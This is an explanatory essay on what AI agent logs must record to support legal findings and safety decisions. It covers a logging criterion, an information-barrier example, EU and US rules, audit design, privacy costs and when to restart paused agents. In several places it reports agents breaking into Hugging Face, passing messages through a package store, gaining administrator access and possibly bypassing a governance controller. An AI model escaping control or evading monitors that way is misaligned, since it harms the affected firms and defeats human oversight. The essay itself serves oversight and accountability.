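Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had to use whatever logs the two companies had kept. A firm about to deploy an AI agent can still choose what to record, but it has to anticipate what a court, a regulator or its own safety staff may ask.

### Events, legal categories and relations

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for such records. It covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether an agent sent protected data outside a firm. It doesn't cover judgements about a system's behaviour in general, such as whether it treats job applicants fairly. Each question has the form "Did an event of legal category C stand in relation R to another event?" According to Janssen, a log can answer it only if it records both of the following, explicitly or in an equivalent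 form:

- which recorded events belong to the legal category
- the relation that the answer depends on, such as whether one piece of data came from another, or whether an approval was still valid when the agent used it

He contrasts this with a bare log, which records that an action took place, when it did, and whether the system permitted it. He applies the criterion to four questions. For each one, it is easy to find two histories that have opposite answers but leave the same bare log:

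| Question | Yes | No, with the same bare log | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the firm? | An agent emailed patients' records to an outsider | It emailed a public brochure | The type of data, and whether the recipient was outside the firm |
| Could a human have intervened? | A supervisor had ten minutes to stop a payment | She had two seconds | Who had the power to stop it, and for how long |
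| Did an information barrier hold? | An agent wrote to traders using public news | It used secret plans for a takeover | Where the message's contents came from, and which side of the barrier each party was on |
| Was delegated authority valid? | An agent used an approval that was in force | The approver had withdrawn it a minute earlier | What the approval covered, and when it began and ended |

### Two agents and an information barrier

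Banks use information barriers to keep confidential information about deals from their traders. In Janssen's example, Agent A can read a deal room, which holds confidential documents, and Agent B can send messages to a trading desk. Suppose the log shows only that A read a file at 10:00 and B sent a message at 10:05, and that the system permitted both. Software that checks each action separately will find nothing wrong, but the barrier failed if information from the file reached the message. The log would look the same whether A saved a summary in a shared folder where B found it or B passed on a newspaper story.

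Now suppose the software numbers each event and records which earlier event it drew on:

| Event | Action | Drew on |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Agent A reads a takeover plan in the deal room | – |
| 102 | Agent A saves a note in a shared folder | 101 |
| 103 | Agent B opens the note | 102 |
| 104 | Agent B sends a message to the trading desk | 103 |

An investigator can follow the numbers from the message back to the plan. She also needs the labels "deal room" and "trading desk", because without them the same chain could describe a harmless message.

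Whether this log establishes a breach depends on how the bank defines one. Under *taint tracking*, the software marks everything an agent produces after it opens confidential material, so B's message counts as a breach even if B ignored the note. Under *noninterference*, the barrier holds only if B's message would have been the same whatever the plan contained. The log of a single run can't show what B would have written otherwise, although an investigator could rerun B with a different note.

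Janssen adds that the links cover only the routes the software tracks. They would miss an employee who reads A's summary on one screen and types it into another. A single unbroken chain can establish that confidential material reached B, but a finding that the barrier held normally requires assurance that the log covers every route.

Even a bare log sometimes settles the question. If the log is complete and shows that Agent A did nothing before 10:05, nothing A read can have reached the message. The criterion is therefore more convincing as a claim about what a logging system must record to answer the question in every case than as a claim about every individual log.

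### Is the criterion trivial?

Janssen claims only that types and relations are necessary. They aren't sufficient, because a firm can record the wrong type, leave out events or falsify the links.

The claim is largely true by definition, since no log can answer a question without the information that the answer depends on. The same is true of Nian and colleagues' result about missing fields. The more substantial claim is that ordinary logs lack this information, and that requires evidence. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if firms' existing logs contained types and relations.

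Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the four questions about real enforcement cases. The first panel would see a bare log, the second would also see links between events, and the third would see both links and legal types. Each expert could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". If the first panel answered questions about relations roughly as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial. Janssen had not yet recruited the experts when he published the report in July 2026, so there were no results.

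The experiment may not be a demanding test, because experts can only guess or abstain if the researchers remove the information that determines an answer. Learning whether the experts abstain would be more informative, since language models rarely did. The experiment also wouldn't show whether a working system can assign the right types.

That is a real difficulty, because an agent may label a file "not personal data" when a court would disagree. A firm can reduce the risk by keeping the file, or a reliable link to a preserved copy, so that a lawyer can classify it later. Janssen's phrase "in an equivalent form" seems to allow this, but the wording also makes the criterion harder to refute.

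A court may be able to make a finding from a log that doesn't settle the question. Suppose B's message named the takeover target, which B does in 2% of its ordinary messages but would do in 60% of messages based on the plan. The likelihood ratio is 30. If the odds of a leak were 1 to 10 before considering the message, they are 3 to 1 after, or a probability of 75%. That may be enough in a civil case, even without a link between the two agents. Janssen says a bare log can raise a suspicion but can't establish a finding. That would be true if a finding required certainty, but it is too strict for the balance of probabilities.

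### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before anything goes wrong, while the revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with claims for harm. In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would restrict the use of AI output in court. They treat records very differently:

| | What must a firm keep? | Who may see it? | What if it is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
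| AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, for at least six months | Authorities, on request | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Product Liability Directive | No list of its own | The injured person, if a court orders disclosure | In some cases, the court presumes a defect |
| Draft Rule 707 | Nothing, but records help to show reliability | The other side needs enough information to respond | The court may exclude the AI output |

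Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to be able to record events automatically. It mostly leaves the contents of the logs to the developer, except for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result.

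Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, including by overriding or stopping it. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to keep the logs that they control. Janssen argues that a bare log may satisfy Article 12 without showing that the oversight in Article 14 was possible. For example, it may show that a payment went out but not whether anyone could have stopped it. He regards this reading as defensible but contestable, and doesn't claim that the Act requires a particular format.

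These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending regulation postponed the high-risk deadlines. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The deadlines are now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Even after those dates, the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it probably wouldn't require logs of a test like ExploitGym.

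The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, or for damage to their property or private data, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

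This presumption less clearly covers a log that never existed or that the manufacturer lawfully deleted. Claimants usually have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, so a log kept for six months may be gone before they sue. But a court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the directive's preamble, this includes products that lack the logging the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The directive therefore resolves some of the doubt against the party that controls the records, but only for harm to individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it.

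In US courts, a party that offers AI output without an expert usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). Proposed Rule 707 would add the reliability tests that apply to expert testimony. The original draft covered "machine-generated" evidence, except the output of simple instruments such as thermometers. The American Association for Justice objected that it could cover routine material such as location data and surveillance footage, according to the National Law Review. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) sets out a narrower draft that covers only AI and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

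An explanatory note to the draft tells judges to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. A party with poor records might therefore be unable to use its own evidence. The rule would apply only to output that resembles an expert's opinion. It would probably cover a language model's conclusion that 700 agents took part in an attack, but not a log entry showing that an agent sent an email at 10:05.

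The rule may never take effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts who spoke to the committee on 15 October 2026 struggled to distinguish AI output from that of ordinary software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that officials were moving towards shelving the project by early November.

### Choosing what to record

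Olegård, Axelsson and Li (2025) argue in *When is logging sufficient?* that a log can be sufficient only for a stated set of questions. They point out that security standards tell organisations to keep logs but give little guidance on what to record. Because nobody can predict every question, they recommend improving the set over time.

Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, show why it is hard to predict what a log will need to contain. In their example, someone leaves a cleaning robot in a room with a vase and returns an hour later to find the vase broken. The robot's log shows when its bumper touched something. The robot usually hits a wall about every 30 seconds, or every 5 seconds when it is turning, so a bump after 15 seconds suggests that it hit the vase. But it may have hit a cat, which then jumped into the vase. A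 record of the robot's position might have shown which happened, if the designer had thought to include one. Kacianka and colleagues therefore want logs that people can extend later, combined with outside observers such as cameras, which also record some events that nobody expected.

In the barrier example, common design measures would help as follows:

| Measure | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
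|---|---|---|
| Typed events | The file was in the deal room and the recipient was a trader | Whether anything passed between the two agents |
| Links between events | B opened a note that A had based on the file | Whether the note affected the message |
| Bindings to versions and inputs | Which model, instructions and copy of the file each agent used | What a different version would have done |
| Completeness markers | No entry of a stated kind is missing from a stated period | Events of other kinds |
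| Hash chains | Nobody changed the entries after the system recorded them | Entries that were false or missing from the start |
| A recorder outside the agents' software | B's message left the bank, even if B's own log omits it | What B did before sending it |

Each measure depends on how the firm implements it. A binding is useful only while the firm keeps both ends of it, as the experiment with the missing citation table showed. A completeness marker is of little use if the software writes "log complete" without counting anything. It is better to number the entries and record the final number in a closing entry.

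The links between events resemble those in a system that Olegård and colleagues built for websites. Each program sends an event number, called a "gretel number", with its message, and the receiving program records the number. If a database's log shows an attack, an investigator can follow these numbers back through the program that queried the database to the web server, whose log contains the attacker's internet address. She doesn't have to match the times of entries, so the method works even if the computers' clocks show different times.

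These links can also expose deletions. If an attacker takes over the program in the middle and deletes its record of receiving a request, the web server's log still shows that the server sent it. To hide the gap, the attacker would have to break into the web server too or attach false numbers to later messages. Olegård and colleagues suggest that the false numbers might produce an unusual pattern, but they didn't build a way to detect it.

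The links show which message led to which, but not what would have happened without the earlier message. This matters more for AI agents than for web servers. If an agent reads 50 documents before writing an email, the log may link all 50 to the email, even though most of them had no effect on what the agent wrote.

### Complete by construction?

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, claims that audit records can be "complete by construction". In this design, a central controller checks what an agent proposes to do at each stage, from forming a plan to carrying out an action, and opens a provisional record of its decision. Other parts of the system carry out the decision and report whether they succeeded, and the system combines the provisional record and these reports into a signed record. An action goes ahead only if every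 part that must approve it does.

This is better than relying on programmers to add log entries. If every action has to pass through the controller, and the controller always makes a record, no action goes unrecorded. A crash halfway through would leave a provisional record with no result, so an investigator could at least see that something is missing.

But the conclusion depends on the first condition. If an agent finds a route around the controller, the records will look as complete as before, like the badge log when someone uses the side door. At OpenAI, a controller would have had to cover the package store that agents used to pass messages, and to remain secure after they gained administrator access to other systems. The records may also not be detailed enough. If the controller approves a command that starts a program, and the program deletes a thousand files, the record of the command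 may not show which files were deleted.

Tallam tested part of the design on 1,000 synthetic workflows. The software worked out a range of possible behaviour from only some of the records, and this range always included everything that had happened. Tallam's definition also requires the range to narrow as more records become available, but Tallam reports that it never shrank, so it is unclear what the test established about this requirement. Tallam leaves a full test with live agents for later, so nobody can yet say how often an agent would get around the controller.

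A log described as "complete by construction" therefore still needs outside evidence that it is complete. Engineers could list every route by which an agent can affect other systems, send harmless test actions along each, and check that the controller recorded them all. They could also compare the controller's records with those of a mail gateway or a bank.

Similarly, a hash chain alone can't show that someone has removed its latest entries, because the earlier ones still fit together. In Tallam's design, anyone who holds a later entry, or a separate copy of the latest fingerprint, can detect the removal. If a firm sent the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour, the auditor could detect changes without reading the log.

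### The costs of recording

A detailed log from an AI assistant might have settled where Dana was at noon, but it might also have shown where she was on every other day she used it. Such a log contains what people asked the agent to do, the documents it opened for them and the messages it sent. It therefore records information about the agent's users and about people who never chose to use it, such as customers whose records it reads. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research showing that record-keeping for accountability can raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance.

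Storage can also be expensive. Suppose a firm's agents take 10 million actions a day. If each log entry is 5 kilobytes, six months of logs will fill about 9 terabytes. If the firm also keeps the documents and web pages that the agents read, at 500 kilobytes per action, it will need about 900 terabytes. Speed seems to be a smaller problem. Nian and colleagues report that checking each action in advance and making a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Olegård and colleagues found that their links used few resources, but that log size remained a problem for larger systems.

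A firm can save space and protect privacy by keeping a document's fingerprint instead of its contents. If someone later produces the document, the fingerprint can show that it is the one the agent used. But if nobody kept a copy, no one can tell whether the document contained protected data. Firms can also delete old entries from a hash chain and leave the rest verifiable, provided they keep the right fingerprints.

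Shi and DiFranzo suggest showing different people different views of the same record. A developer may need the full sequence of an agent's actions. Someone affected by one action may only need to know what the agent did, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible, and how to ask for a correction. This limits who sees private information, although the organisation still has to store it.

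### A trace is not accountability

If a travel agent's AI system cancels the wrong passenger's flight, the company may have a perfect log of the cancellation even though the passenger receives no notice and has nobody to complain to. For Shi and DiFranzo, accountability requires someone who can question the organisation, judge its answer and make it put things right. A log can supply evidence for this process but can't replace it.

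They examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, to see which controls the documents clearly described:

| Control | Documents that clearly describe it |
|---|---|
| How the agent's tools connect to other systems | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop an action | 6 |
| Checks that are independent of the agent | 4 |
| Ways to reverse or repair an action | 2 |
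| Ways for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. The counts also cover only what developers and researchers describe in public, so they may miss some systems' controls. Still, an outsider who reads these documents will learn much more about how agents act than about what happens when they make mistakes.

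Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable unless people can audit it. This is plausible if accountability means identifying which component broke which rule. But a law could make the operator pay for any harm its agent causes, whatever the reason. The injured person would still have to show that the agent caused the harm, but wouldn't need a log of its instructions or reasoning. Such a rule can compensate people even when records are poor, but it won't help engineers prevent the next failure.

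### Resuming a paused system

A developer that has paused its agents after a break-in must decide whether to restart them. A court deciding who should pay for the break-in may use some of the same logs, but it has a different question to answer:

| | Liability for the break-in | Restarting the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did these agents cause this harm, and who is responsible? | How likely are the agents to cause similar harm again? |
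| Main records | The agents' actions, the versions in use, and the approvals in force at the time | Near misses, tests since the repair, and how often the monitors miss a problem |
| Standard | Usually the balance of probabilities | A threshold based on the costs of delay and harm |
| If doubt remains | The claimant usually loses | The agents should usually stay paused |

The developer can use the earlier formula to decide whether to restart the agents. Suppose another break-in would be 200 times as bad as an unnecessary further pause. The developer should then keep the agents paused if the chance of another break-in is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. A 3% chance is enough to justify the pause, although a claimant with a 3% chance of being right would lose in court.

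Clean test runs alone may not be enough assurance. If a harmful action has probability *p* in each run and the monitors detect a share *c* of these actions, the chance of detecting none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *cp*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/(*cn*). After 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1% per run if the monitors detect every harmful action and about 2% if they detect half.

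If the developer plans 1,000 runs after the restart and wants the total risk below 0.5%, the risk per run must be below about 0.0005%. To show this, the developer would need 600,000 clean test runs that resemble real use, or 1.2 million if the monitors catch only half of harmful actions. A developer would usually do better to remove the route the agents used, for example by running them on machines with no outside connection, and then test that the route is closed. If a fault is diagnosable, meaning that it always shows within a fixed number of steps, engineers can also rule it out by waiting that many steps without seeing it.

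It can sometimes be safe to restart agents without finding the cause of an incident. If either of two faults could have let the agents out, and the developer has repaired both, restarting may be safe even though nobody knows which fault they used. A court might still need to know which one it was if different companies were responsible for the two faults. Conversely, a company may admit liability at once without knowing how to prevent another incident.

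A repair can also fall short, as when OpenAI replaced its package store less than a week before agents broke into Hugging Face. Evidence that someone had compromised the old store was a good reason to replace it, but it did not show that agents could not misuse the new one.

Repairs can also destroy evidence a court will need. Engineers who restore a server from a clean copy may erase the logs of the attack, and a developer that deletes a dangerous model can no longer rerun it to investigate why it acted as it did. Before making repairs, the developer should copy the logs, settings and model versions, and store the copies where the agents can't reach them.
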